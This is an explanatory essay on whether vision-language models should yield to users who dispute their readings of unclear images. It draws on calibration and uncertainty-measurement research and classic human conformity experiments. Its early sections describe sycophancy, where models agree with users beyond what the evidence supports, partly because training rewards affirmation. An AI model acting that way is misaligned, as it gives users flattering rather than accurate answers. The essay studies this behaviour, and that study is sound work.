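# Does AI deference to users rise with perceptual uncertainty, and should it?

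## What are deference and perceptual uncertainty?

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes in images and text and answers in text. People use these models to read signs, describe photographs and check documents. When a user disputes an answer, the model can keep it, revise it or give in. Perceptual uncertainty, which is doubt about what an image shows, may affect both how often the model sides with the user and whether it has good reason to.

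For example, a user might show a model a photograph of a front door with a blurred house number. The model reads the number as 3, and the user replies that it is 8.

Deference means moving one's answer towards what another party has said, for whatever reason, and the term implies no blame. A model that changes its answer to 8 has deferred, and so has a model that still answers 3 but with less confidence. Deferring as much as the other party's reliability warrants is rational updating, and deferring more than that is capitulation. A change to 8 is probably rational updating if the user is standing at the door, but it may well be capitulation if the user is guessing from the same photograph. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users more than the evidence justifies, so establishing it takes a pattern over many exchanges.

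We cannot tell which of these took place by checking whether the number is 8. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue that a revision should be judged by the support available when the model made it. A model can be given credible evidence for a wrong answer, or a baseless assertion that happens to be true. Their term "factual sycophancy" fits this rule a little awkwardly because it covers only movement towards a user's mistaken belief, and the model cannot detect that the belief is mistaken. Capitulation, as defined here, does not depend on who was right.

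### Informational and normative influence

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard distinguish two reasons people yield to others. Informational influence is yielding because one takes the other party's view as evidence about the facts. Normative influence is yielding to gain approval or avoid conflict, whatever one believes. The two usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. A person can voice an opinion he disbelieves in order to fit in, or accept an opponent's view as evidence without wanting to agree. Deutsch and Gerard also imagine someone who judges which of two lines is longer in an optical illusion, then learns that an instrument he considers infallible gave the other answer. He may well change his mind because he takes the instrument's reading as evidence, since he has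 little reason to seek its approval.

The term "normative influence" can apply to a model even if the model doesn't want to be liked. As Shapira and colleagues recount, human raters and the automated graders used in training both give higher scores to responses that affirm the user, so training can reward agreement even where the user is wrong. The model may then seem to behave just like a person who agrees to keep the peace. Normative influence should shrink when nobody can tell who gave the answer, as Deutsch and Gerard predicted for people, whereas informational influence should grow with the user's reliability.

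Informational influence is not always rational updating, because a model can treat "it is 8" purely as evidence about the digit and still give it far too much weight. Shapira and colleagues think that much of what looks like flattery is this overweighting of evidence.

### Three sources of doubt

The model might be unsure of the house number because the photograph is blurred. It might also be unsure when the photograph is sharp, because its vision is weak and it confuses digits that a person could tell apart. Or the photograph might show two doors, numbered 3 and 8, so the question "What is the house number?" has no single right answer.

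Machine learning research commonly distinguishes aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. *FUSE* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in vision-language models, attributes aleatoric uncertainty to ambiguity or noise in the input, and epistemic uncertainty to a model's weak knowledge or unfamiliar data. These terms don't quite suit this report because the blurred digit and the two doors both count as aleatoric. Research on why people disagree about images separates the two cases. *Why Does a Visual Question Have Different Answers?* (2019) uses one label for images too poor to read and another for good images whose question allows several valid interpretations. *VQA Therapy* (2023) uses seven such labels, including one for subjective questions and one for answers that differ only in their level of detail.

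If the picture shows two doors, a user who says "8" is explaining which door he meant. He is the authority on that, so the model should accept his answer. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) gives a parallel from text, the question "Who won the championship in 2024?", which can't be answered until somebody names the championship.

The other two cases are harder, and they call for different behaviour. Weak vision produces private uncertainty, which the user may not share. The model's evidence is poor but the user's claim is as reliable as ever, so it makes sense for the model to move a long way towards that claim. Blur produces shared uncertainty, which comes from the stimulus and affects both the model and the user. Because the user's evidence is now poor too, the model has much less reason to move.

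Deutsch and Gerard proposed that people become more open to influence as they grow less certain of their own judgement, but less open to informational influence as they grow less certain of the judgement of others. Someone who thinks a stimulus is hard for everybody has no reason to trust the others more than himself, unless, say, three unsure judges agree. Deutsch and Gerard acknowledged that they had no data on the effect of uncertainty about others. They added that less confident people should also be more susceptible to normative influence, because they are less committed to their own answers. So if a model yields more often on blurred images, its uncertainty does not yet excuse it, because social pressure would produce the same trend.

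Blur makes both the AI and the user uncertain only if the user relies on the same image. A user who lives in the house shown, for example, has evidence that the blur doesn't affect.

### Probability, log-odds and calibration

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to the digit being 3 and 0.2 to its being 8. If those probabilities are accurate, an answer of 3 will be right in four out of five such cases. Calling these probabilities the model's "beliefs" does not require any theory of its inner life. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), a framework for telling sycophancy from rational updating, uses "beliefs" to mean the probabilities a model gives when asked, and treats them as behavioural commitments.

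Log-odds are the same information on another scale:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to its answer, 3, and a user says the answer is 8. We can compare the two using log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A probability of 0.5 gives zero, and the model's 0.8 gives ln 4, or about 1.39. Let the user's reliability, r, be the probability that his claim is correct, and let it be 0.7. His "8" then counts for ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, against the model's 3. Subtracting leaves 0.54, which corresponds to a probability of 0.63. Rational updating therefore lowers the model's confidence in 3 from 0.80 to 0.63, so its answer should still be 3, and switching to 8 would be capitulation.

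The same sum shows why the source of doubt matters. Suppose the model's probability for 3 falls to 0.6, which is 0.41 in log-odds. If the cause is the model's weak vision and the user sees clearly, with r at 0.95, the user's claim subtracts 2.94 and the probability of 3 drops to 0.07. If the cause is a blur that also lowers r to 0.6, the two pieces of evidence cancel and the probability of 3 is 0.5.

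All this assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. If a model reads 100 house numbers with a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80 right, it is calibrated on them; if it gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. *Know What You do not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) describes how to calculate it: sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band.

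Poor calibration distorts deference even when a model combines evidence correctly. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was better calibrated. In log-odds, 98% is 3.89 and 82% is 1.52. In a choice between two answers, a user who disagrees and is right nine times in ten contributes 2.20, which is enough to overturn an answer held at 82% but not one held at 98%. Such overconfidence makes a model defer too little, the opposite of sycophancy.

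A model can also be well calibrated without its confidence distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ProbabilityBench* that a predictor which always reports the base rate is calibrated. A model that gets 70% of house numbers right could state 0.7 for every one, sharp or blurred, and be calibrated without indicating which readings to doubt. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

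### How to measure a model's uncertainty

A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The most direct measure of its doubt is the probability it gives to the answer token, such as "3". Companies often withhold these probabilities for commercial models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench*. The probabilities also depend on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open models, kept each answer fixed and changed only the text before it. The average token probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Post-training, which turns a raw model into a chat assistant, raised the calibration error of six open-weight models on multiple-choice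 questions by an average of 13 percentage points, according to Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that token probabilities may be less reliable for recent reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

One can instead ask the model how likely it is to be right. This works with any model, and some do it well. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored 15 frontier models by the mean squared gap between stated probability and outcome, where lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103 and a human volunteer scored 0.105, but five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random with a 25% chance of being right and stating that probability. On very hard material, the stated probabilities can be far off. In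 *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open mathematical problems that it rated as within reach. It gave itself a 62% chance of success on average and resolved 10% of the problems.

For images, the main worry is that a model's stated confidence hardly changes with how much it can see. Borszukovszki and colleagues added noise, blur and compression to photographs in five steps and tested three older models (GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus). On easy questions, average confidence stayed above accuracy at every step. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) reports a starker case in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model tested on photographs of food. In severe low light, its accuracy fell from 0.99 to 0.22, about chance for four options, but its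 stated confidence was still 0.87. The same model's token probability did much better under milder damage, with an AUROC mostly above 0.9, but it also barely changed in severe low light. The study used 100 images and a very small model, so it is weak evidence about frontier systems. However, *Seeing without Looking* (2026) also found that vision-language models rarely chose "unknown" when the image was degraded, even though it was one of the options.

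Stated confidence is also flawed because it partly reflects who gave the answer, which bears directly on deference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models the same answer either as their own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Stated confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked.

The remaining approach is to ask the same question many times and look at the spread of the answers. Entropy puts a number on the spread:

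H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of repeats that gave each answer. If all 100 repeats give 3, H is 0 bits. If 80 give 3 and 20 give 8, H is 0.72 bits, and an even split between two answers gives 1 bit. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measures uncertainty this way on multiple-choice questions, with 50 or 100 repeats per question. For free text, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) first groups answers that mean the same, so that "3" and "It's number three" count as the same answer.

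Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, does not help when a model is systematically wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, isolated such errors by collecting wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 further samples. Semantic entropy distinguished these errors from correct answers at about chance level or worse (AUROC 0.36 to 0.54), compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied. Larger models did not make fewer of these consistent errors. A model can therefore have zero entropy and still be wrong, and it should then consider a reliable user's correction. Guo and colleagues, however, call zero entropy "absolute certainty" and count any deference there as pure sycophancy.

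Images make the problem worse. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) shows an ambiguous picture of a bag that a model calls a "pouch" every time, so the entropy of its answers is near zero. When the picture is slightly altered, the model also answers "bag" and "pocket". The paper proposes measuring the spread of answers across such altered copies while keeping the question the same.

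Entropy can also be too high because, according to *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026), it counts several valid answers as doubt. For example, a model that reads both doors perfectly but alternates between 3 and 8 would score a full bit. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that, in reasoning models, agreement among repeats predicted correctness less well than stated confidence did at the same number of samples.

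Even a perfect measure of this kind would not show why the model is uncertain. A probability of 0.6 on "3" could arise because the photograph is blurred or because the model is poor at reading images. To tell these apart, an experimenter has to degrade the image by known amounts or check how well people read it.

### Does deference rise, and should it?

Whether models move further towards the user as an image becomes less clear is a descriptive question, and how far they should move is a normative one. "Normative" here means setting a standard and is unrelated to normative influence. Experiments mostly report the switch rate, which is the share of trials on which a model leaves its first answer after a challenge. A hypothetical model might have a switch rate of 10% for sharp house numbers and 40% for blurred ones.

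This does not yet show that deference has risen. A model whose readings split evenly between 3 and 8 will change its answer about half the time when asked again, even if the user makes no claim. Some challenges also attribute no belief to the user, such as "consider this alternative option", which Guo and colleagues used in their main runs. The switch rate can also rise while the model gives the user's word the same weight. With r at 0.7, the claim "8" always lowers the log-odds of 3 by 0.85. A model that gave 3 a probability of 0.8 would still answer 3, but a model that gave it 0.6 would switch to 8.

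A rise in deference doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, either. Atwell and colleagues object to counting switches because the user's statement may be valid evidence. They object to measuring accuracy because it catches only the switches that turn out badly and requires a known right answer. The alternative is to compare the model with an ideal observer, a calculated benchmark that combines its own evidence with the user's claim by Bayes' rule. Suppose this observer assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 3 on every blurred photograph. If the user sees clearly and r is 0.95, the observer switches every time the user objects, so a model that switches on 40% of trials defers too little. If the user sees the same blur and r is 0.55, the observer never switches, so the same model defers too much.

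## Do people defer more when a stimulus is harder to judge?

People tend to defer more when a stimulus is harder to judge, but in the experiment that varied difficulty most sharply, they did so only when they had a reason to care about being right. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1930s, mostly by letting people hear others' judgments of something they could all see.

### A light that did not move

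Muzafer Sherif used an extremely hard-to-judge stimulus in *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception* (1935). He showed people in a dark room a point of light about 15 feet away and asked how many inches it had moved. The light was still, but a single light in darkness seems to drift, an illusion called the autokinetic effect. Judging alone, people gave quite different estimates, though each person was fairly consistent. A few days later, Sherif put them in groups of three and had them say their estimates aloud. The estimates drew together, and Macmillan's *Sherif conformity studies on norm formation* plots the convergence over three days. When Sherif then tested the same people alone, they kept to the group's figure.

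A person who agrees only to avoid conflict should go back to his own estimate once nobody is listening. Sherif's subjects didn't do this in the last step, so they had probably taken the other estimates as evidence, and they had very little other evidence to go on. His experiment shows that people influence each other when the stimulus gives them almost no information. But Sherif didn't test an easy version of the task, so we can't conclude that they would have influenced each other less if the light had really moved.

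### Clear lines and a wrong majority

Solomon Asch tested conformity on a task that almost nobody gets wrong. As he describes in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955), he asked groups of seven to nine male college students to say which of three lines matched a standard line in length. Only one student in each group was a real subject. The rest were confederates, who answered as the experimenter had instructed, and on 12 of the 18 trials in the main series they all named the same wrong line. The real subject answered near the end, after hearing most of them. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that Asch's 123 subjects made errors on 36.8% of the trials on which the group was wrong, while people who judged the lines alone made almost none.

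This was not necessarily pure normative influence, even though the subjects could see the right answer. Deutsch and Gerard pointed out that a subject with his eyes closed might safely stake his life on the unanimous judgement of the others, who had every appearance of trying to answer correctly. With his eyes open, he found that their judgement conflicted with what he saw, and he normally trusted both.

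Asch's own variations are more useful here than a comparison of his results with Sherif's, because the two studies differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of difficulty. The wrong line in Asch's main series was off by between 0.75 and 1.75 inches, and he found that people yielded less when the error was larger. But according to Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016), some people still went along with the group when the lines differed by 7 inches.

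Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, looked for the same pattern across 133 experiments that used Asch's line task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. On average, people conformed on 29% of the trials in which the group was wrong, with rates in individual experiments ranging from 0% to 60%. Bond and Smith measured the ambiguity of the stimulus by the average size of the majority's error, because a small error is harder to spot. In the 97 experiments from the United States, conformity rose by 0.17 standard deviations for each inch the error shrank, after controlling for factors such as the size of the majority and the share of women. This effect was small compared with the average effect of facing a majority, which was 0.92 standard deviations. In the full international set, the trend was in the same direction but was not statistically significant.

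That is weak support, but the test was also weak. Half the experiments used the lines from Asch's main series, sometimes with small changes, and every error in that series was fairly easy to see. Bond and Smith also left out experiments that removed the lines before people answered. They therefore compared clear stimuli with very clear ones, across studies that differed in many other ways. Their statistical model for the American studies also failed a test of fit.

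Repeats of Asch's conformity experiment have had mixed results. Bond and Smith found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. They also cite Perrin and Spencer, who could not reproduce Asch's result with British students in 1981, and Lalancette and Standing, who found no conformity among Canadian students in 1990. Other European studies from the same years found rates close to Asch's. Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 at the University of Bern, with five confederates per group, and people gave the wrong answer on 33% of critical trials. The rate varied from 10% to 47% across sets of lines, a wide range for a task that is supposed to be easy throughout.

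### Judging from memory

Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students at New York University each judge two series of 18 line comparisons. In each series, the other members of the group were unanimously wrong on 12. The lines stayed in view while people answered in one series. To make the other series harder, the experimenter removed the lines and waited about three seconds before asking for the first answer.

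On average, people gave the group's wrong answer on 2.20 of 12 trials with the lines in view and 2.60 from memory. This rise, from 18% to 22%, was statistically significant but small. Judging from memory does seem to have been harder, at least for many of them, since 51 students said they had felt surer with the lines in view and only 2 said the reverse.

Those averages combine conditions with quite different procedures. In some, the student sat face to face with three confederates and spoke his answers. In others, he sat behind a partition, pressed a button, and saw lights that supposedly showed three other students' choices. The results below are for students who had not written down an answer beforehand.

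| Mean errors out of 12 | Lines in view | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 3.00 | 4.08 |
| Anonymous | 2.77 | 3.15 |

Removing the lines added about one error in the face-to-face condition and about 0.4 in the anonymous one. If doubt only made people more open to information, the increase should have been the same in both conditions. The larger increase in the face-to-face condition fits Deutsch and Gerard's view that doubt also weakens resistance to social pressure. But each condition had only 13 students, and the difference between the two increases was not significant. Many students in the anonymous condition also did not realise that the others couldn't identify them.

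Judging the lines from memory no longer increased errors when students first wrote their answer on a sheet of paper that they would later throw away. Face to face, these students made 0.92 errors on average with the lines in view and 0.75 from memory. Writing down an answer first reduced errors far more than seeing the lines did.

The order of the two series also mattered. Students who began with the memory series averaged 5.71 errors in total, compared with 4.12 for those who began with the lines in view. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that someone who has given in once, when he was unsure, gives in more readily afterwards, even when he can see the answer. If so, how much a person defers on one question may depend on how hard the earlier ones were.

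Another reason not to expect a large rise from this experiment is that the experimenter removed the lines before anyone had spoken. The confederates therefore seemed to be relying on memory too, which gave students less reason to follow them.

### When being right matters

In all the experiments described so far, little depended on the individual's accuracy, so a subject could go along with the group to avoid an awkward moment and lose nothing. Baron, Vandello and Brunsman (1996), in *The Forgotten Variable in Conformity Research*, asked whether people would still conform if they had a reason to be accurate. The forgotten variable is the importance of the task.

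Their first study had 90 participants, each of whom worked alongside two confederates. Open Textbooks' *The Importance of the Task* (2016) describes the main task, which imitated an eyewitness identification. Participants saw a photograph of one person, then a line-up of four that included the same person, possibly in different clothes, and had to call out his number. On the critical trials, both confederates answered first and gave the same wrong number. The researchers measured conformity by how often the participant repeated it.

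Baron and colleagues varied difficulty by changing the viewing time. In the easy condition, participants saw the first photograph for 5 seconds and the line-up for 10. In the hard condition, they saw the photograph for half a second and the line-up for one second. The experimenters varied importance by changing what they said about the test. They told some participants that it measured eyewitness ability, that police and courts would use the results, and that the most accurate 12% would win $20. They told others that it was only a pilot study. Each participant had one level of difficulty and one level of importance, so there were four groups of about 22 people.

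| Rate of conformity | Task unimportant | Task important |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (5 and 10 seconds) | about a third | 15% |
| Hard (0.5 and 1 second) | 35% | 51% |

When people had plenty of time to look and nothing was at stake, they conformed about as often as Asch's subjects had. Making accuracy important cut conformity by about half on this easy task but raised it by 16 percentage points on the hard one.

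This crossover is hard to explain unless people conformed both to fit in and because they took the confederates' answers as evidence. On this account, most people knew the right answer on the easy task, and some gave the wrong one to avoid disagreeing, but they were less willing to do so when it might cost them $20. On the hard task they did not know the answer, so the more they wanted to be right, the more they relied on the confederates' answers. If people had conformed only to fit in, the prize should have reduced conformity on both tasks. If they had conformed only because they took the answers as evidence, there should have been little conformity for the prize to reduce on the easy task, where they could see for themselves who was in the line-up.

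Poggio and Douglass (2007) point out in *The Impact of Task Difficulty, Defendant's Race, and Race Salience on Conformity* that when the task was unimportant (the left-hand column of the table), people conformed about equally often whether it was easy or hard. Difficulty made a large difference only when accuracy mattered, raising conformity from 15% to 51%. This doesn't fit very well with Deutsch and Gerard's idea that doubt makes people more open to social pressure as well as to information, because social pressure should have had the most influence when the task was unimportant. However, the groups were small enough to hide a modest effect.

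Comparing the two rows is complicated because some of the apparent conformity on the hard task must be ordinary error that happened to match the confederates' wrong answer. The line-up had four people, so a participant who saw nothing and guessed would pick that answer a quarter of the time. The rise from 35% to 51% is easier to trust because viewing time was the same in both groups, and people who were trying harder should, if anything, have made fewer mistakes of their own.

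The increase on difficult tasks is the better-supported half of the crossover, because Baron and colleagues found it again in a second study, while the decrease on the easy task comes from the first study alone. The inference about motives is also indirect. A participant with $20 at stake might have become nervous and doubted his own eyes. He would still have been treating the confederates as evidence, but because he had lost confidence, not because he was trying harder to be accurate.

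### Later tests of incentives

Franzen and Mader think Baron and colleagues' sample was rather small, which they suggest might explain why incentives had opposite effects in different conditions. In their own experiment, conformity was 25% among the half of participants who could earn one Swiss franc for each correct answer, and 33% among the others. Franzen and Mader conclude that this casts doubt on earlier findings that incentives increase conformity.

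That conclusion seems too strong. Their participants judged lines that stayed in front of them, so the closest comparison is Baron and colleagues' easy task, where incentives also reduced conformity. Some of the line differences were small, but judging them was never nearly as hard as recognising a face seen for half a second. The Swiss result supports the part of the crossover that most needed replication, that incentives reduce conformity on easy tasks, but it doesn't test whether they increase conformity on hard ones.

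Other studies that Franzen and Mader review mostly fit this reading, with one exception. Bhanot and Williamson (2020) gave 391 people online 60 trivia questions and displayed the most popular answer beside each. Paying people for correct answers made them choose the popular answer more often. Trivia questions are hard for anyone who doesn't know the fact, so they resemble the hard task. Fujita and Mori (2017) found that conformity on Asch's line task disappeared when they rewarded people individually, though only ten people were in that condition. The exception is a study by Andersson and colleagues, in which individual incentives weakened conformity in predictions of stock prices. Stock prices are extremely hard to predict, so a simple reading of the crossover implies that incentives should have strengthened conformity. People may doubt that anybody can predict stock prices, and therefore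 see less value in other forecasters' opinions.

The effect of rewarding accuracy also depends on who gets the reward. Deutsch and Gerard promised theatre tickets to every member of the five most accurate groups. Students in this condition made an average of 12.47 errors out of 24, about twice the 5.92 made by students who answered under the same anonymous arrangement without a prize. Almost half of the students offered the prize mentioned feeling an obligation to the rest of the group, and none of those without a prize did. An incentive for accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee that people will weigh evidence more carefully, since this one also gave them a reason to worry about letting their group down.

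### Witnesses who compare notes

When two people have seen the same event, each may remember parts that the other missed. When one person's account takes on details from the other's, psychologists call this memory conformity. Studies of it are closer to a conversation between two people than Asch's experiment is, and several vary how good each person believes their own evidence is.

In *When Eyewitnesses Talk*, Wright, Memon and colleagues describe an experiment by Gabbert, Memon and Wright (2007) in which pairs of participants viewed several pictures. The experimenters told each person that they had seen a scene for either half as long or twice as long as their partner. Those who thought they had seen it for less time were more likely to believe their partner's account. They had reason to doubt their own memory in particular, whereas in Deutsch and Gerard's memory series everyone lost sight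 of the lines at the same time.

Wright and colleagues report that people also trust another person's memory more when that person appears more confident. Poggio and Douglass recount a study in which the members of each pair read different versions of a storybook. The thief had an accomplice in one version and acted alone in the other. Neither member was a confederate, and both remembered their own version accurately at first. After discussing the story as if they were talking to a police officer, they were likely to settle on a single version, usually that of the more confident partner.

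But people can also defer to someone who is confident and wrong. Three employees were present when Timothy McVeigh rented the truck used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. Two at first thought he had come alone. The third, who was surer of his memory, believed there had been an accomplice, and after they discussed it, the other two came to believe this too. The FBI now thinks the "accomplice" was an innocent customer who rented a different truck the next day.

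People also consider who the other witnesses are. Skagerberg and Wright (2009) showed students a film of a phone theft and then a line-up that did not include the thief, so every choice was wrong. They told the students that either 97% or 4% of earlier participants had made the same choice, and that these participants were either schoolchildren or police officers. Students rated their own memories much more highly when told that most police officers had agreed with them than when told that few had. When the others were children, the percentage made no difference. The students were in effect estimating the reliability of the source, r, and weighting its opinion accordingly. Police officers may not have better memories for faces, though, and students who overestimated them would have given their choices too much weight.

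Most of this looks like informational influence, and tests with private answers support that reading. Wright and colleagues found large conformity effects whether people answered in private or in public. But a conforming answer given in private may come from a false memory rather than from weighing the evidence. In another part of their work, Gabbert and colleagues had people discuss an event with a partner and later write their own accounts, marking anything they remembered only from the conversation. People left about half of the wrong details unmarked because they believed they had seen them. Someone who can't tell a partner's evidence from their own is no longer deferring deliberately.

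### From a wrong majority to a single user

Asch, Deutsch and Gerard, and Baron and colleagues all instructed their confederates to be wrong on the trials that counted, so every participant who yielded gave a wrong answer. Yielding could still have been reasonable, because participants had no way of knowing about the instructions. On the hard task of Baron and colleagues, participants saw a face for half a second and then heard two apparently honest people agree on a number. If two people who agree under those conditions are usually right, following them was sensible, and participants were being stubborn in some of the 49% of answers that did not follow them. If they are usually wrong, participants followed them too often, at 51%. We can't tell which from the experiment, because its score does not depend on how reliable the confederates seemed.

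Asch's subjects also faced a group, whereas a chatbot usually faces one user. Themantic Education reports that conformity in Asch's experiments was close to zero with one confederate, 13.6% with two and 31.8% with three. The near-zero rate probably holds only for easy stimuli, so it may not mean that one user would have little influence on a chatbot. Asch's subjects could see the lines clearly, and one person's word is weak evidence against a clear view. In the eyewitness studies, a single partner could be persuasive when a memory was incomplete or the partner seemed to have had the better look. However, none of these experiments varied both difficulty and the number of opponents.

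The order of events also differs. Asch's subjects heard the others before answering, while a model has normally answered by the time the user objects. The model's position is closer to that of Deutsch and Gerard's students who wrote down their answers first, and among those students the effect of difficulty disappeared. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears as their own, which suggests that answering first might also make a model stick to its answer, though this would need to be tested.

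Researchers have since adapted Asch's design for language models, but the design of Baron and colleagues would be more informative. The closest equivalent of their $20 is probably a prompt that stresses how much accuracy matters. If a model yields on sharp images in order to please the user, such a prompt should make it yield less. On blurred images, the prompt should make the model yield more, provided the model treats the user's claim as evidence and has some reason to think the user can see better than it can.

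## What does another's opinion change in a perceptual judgement?

Someone who answers "8" after hearing another person say "8" may have needed less evidence for that answer than before. He may also have become worse at telling a 3 from an 8. Researchers can't separate these two effects by counting how often he agrees, but they can with signal detection theory. With a related model, the drift-diffusion model, they can also use response times to study how the opinion influenced the decision.

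### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose an observer looks at many blurred photographs of house-number digits, half of them 3s and half 8s. Each photograph gives him some amount of evidence that the digit is an 8. Because the blur varies, some 3s look more like an 8 than some 8s do. If we plot the evidence from all the 3s, we get a bell-shaped distribution. The 8s give a second one further to the right, and the two overlap. The observer answers "8" whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold, called his criterion.

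A hit is an answer of "8" to an 8, and a false alarm is an answer of "8" to a 3. Let H be the share of 8s that produce hits and FA the share of 3s that produce false alarms. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are then:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −(z(H) + z(FA)) / 2

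Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, measured in standard deviations. The value c is the criterion's position relative to their midpoint. When c is zero, the observer favours neither answer, and when it is negative, he favours "8". Both formulas assume the two distributions are equally wide.

Here are two ways in which a user's claim that the digit is an 8 could affect this observer:

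| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| User says "8", criterion moves | 93% | 31% | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| User says "8", sensitivity falls | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 |

When only the criterion moves, the observer says "8" more often whatever the digit is. He recognises more of the 8s and misreads more of the 3s, but he can tell the digits apart as well as before. When sensitivity falls, perhaps because the remark distracted him, he makes more mistakes on both digits but does not favour the user's answer. The false-alarm rate is 31% in both cases, so an experiment that included only wrong claims, as on the critical trials of Asch and of Baron and colleagues, would show the same amount of "conformity" in each.

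Researchers also have to analyse opposite claims separately. Suppose the user says "8" on half the trials and "3" on the rest, regardless of the digit, and the observer's criterion moves by 0.5 towards each claim. Pooling the trials gives 81% hits and 19% false alarms, so d′ seems to drop from 2.0 to about 1.8 even though the observer sees just as well.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports a real case in which only the criterion moved. In the study, 376 volunteers rated, on a seven-point scale, how sure they were that two photographs showed the same person. Some also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which was supposedly the decision of a computer or of another human. The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the scale, but volunteers discriminated between matching and non-matching faces equally well with and without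 them. This is evidence against an earlier suggestion that such labels reduce sensitivity by drawing attention away from the faces. Labels from humans and computers had the same effect, even though the volunteers trusted humans less than computers to identify people.

### Starting point and drift rate

Signal detection theory treats a decision as based on a single reading of the evidence. In the drift-diffusion model, the observer adds up noisy evidence over time and answers when the total reaches one of two thresholds, one for "8" and one for "3". The drift rate is the average speed at which the total moves towards a threshold, and it is higher for a clear stimulus than for a blurred one. The model also has parameters for the distance between the thresholds, which reflects caution, and for the time taken by other steps, such as pressing a button.

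An opinion could move the starting point, so that the observer leans towards "8" before looking and needs less visual evidence to choose it. Or it could change the drift rate, so that each moment of looking counts more towards "8". Many researchers interpret the first as a bias in the decision and the second as a change in how people process what they see.

The answers alone barely distinguish the two. Put the thresholds at +1 for "8" and −1 for "3", and let the noise have a variance of 1 per unit of time. With a starting point s and a drift rate v, the probability of answering "8" is:

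P("8") = (1 − e^(−2v(1+s))) / (1 − e^(−4v))

Suppose the drift rate v is 0.7 for an 8 and −0.7 for a 3. An observer who starts at zero says "8" to 80% of the 8s and 20% of the 3s. Moving the starting point to 0.3 raises these figures to 89% and 33%, and adding 0.3 to both drift rates instead raises them to 88% and 31%. These results are so similar that researchers need response times to tell the two changes apart. Moving the starting point mainly adds fast answers, because its effect fades as evidence comes in, while a changed drift rate keeps acting for as long as the person looks.

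A constant change in drift also affects answers most when the stimulus is unclear. If the picture favours neither digit (v = 0), adding 0.3 to the drift raises the share of "8" answers from 50% to 65%. If the digit is a very clear 3 (v = −2), the same addition raises it only from 2% to 3%. As in the earlier log-odds example, yielding rises with difficulty even though the opinion has the same weight throughout.

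### Experiments with people

The human studies disagree about which of these two things an opinion changes. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* (Toelch, Panizza and Heekeren, 2018) found that it changes the starting point. Participants, 33 in one experiment and 36 in another, judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. The researchers adjusted the dots so that each person was right about 70% of the time when judging alone. Two arrows on top of the dots supposedly showed what two other players in the room had chosen, but the researchers had made these choices up.

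People became more accurate when both arrows pointed the right way and less accurate when both pointed the wrong way. The response times fitted a shift in the starting point, and Toelch and colleagues found no evidence that the arrows alone changed the drift rate. In a version with clearer dots, people were more accurate on their own, but the arrows had similar effects, so this study gives little evidence that people defer less when the stimulus is clearer.

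Toelch and colleagues added social pressure by letting a participant's choices affect the other players' pay. They prompted participants to go along with the other players before some trials and to go against them before others. In one experiment, the other players gained a cent when the participant followed the prompt and was right. In the other, they lost a cent when the participant defied the prompt and was wrong. Prompts to go along moved the starting point further towards the arrows. Prompts to go against moved it back and also lowered the drift rate, especially when the other players could lose money. Both the arrows and the pressure changed the starting point, so we can't use it to tell informational from normative influence.

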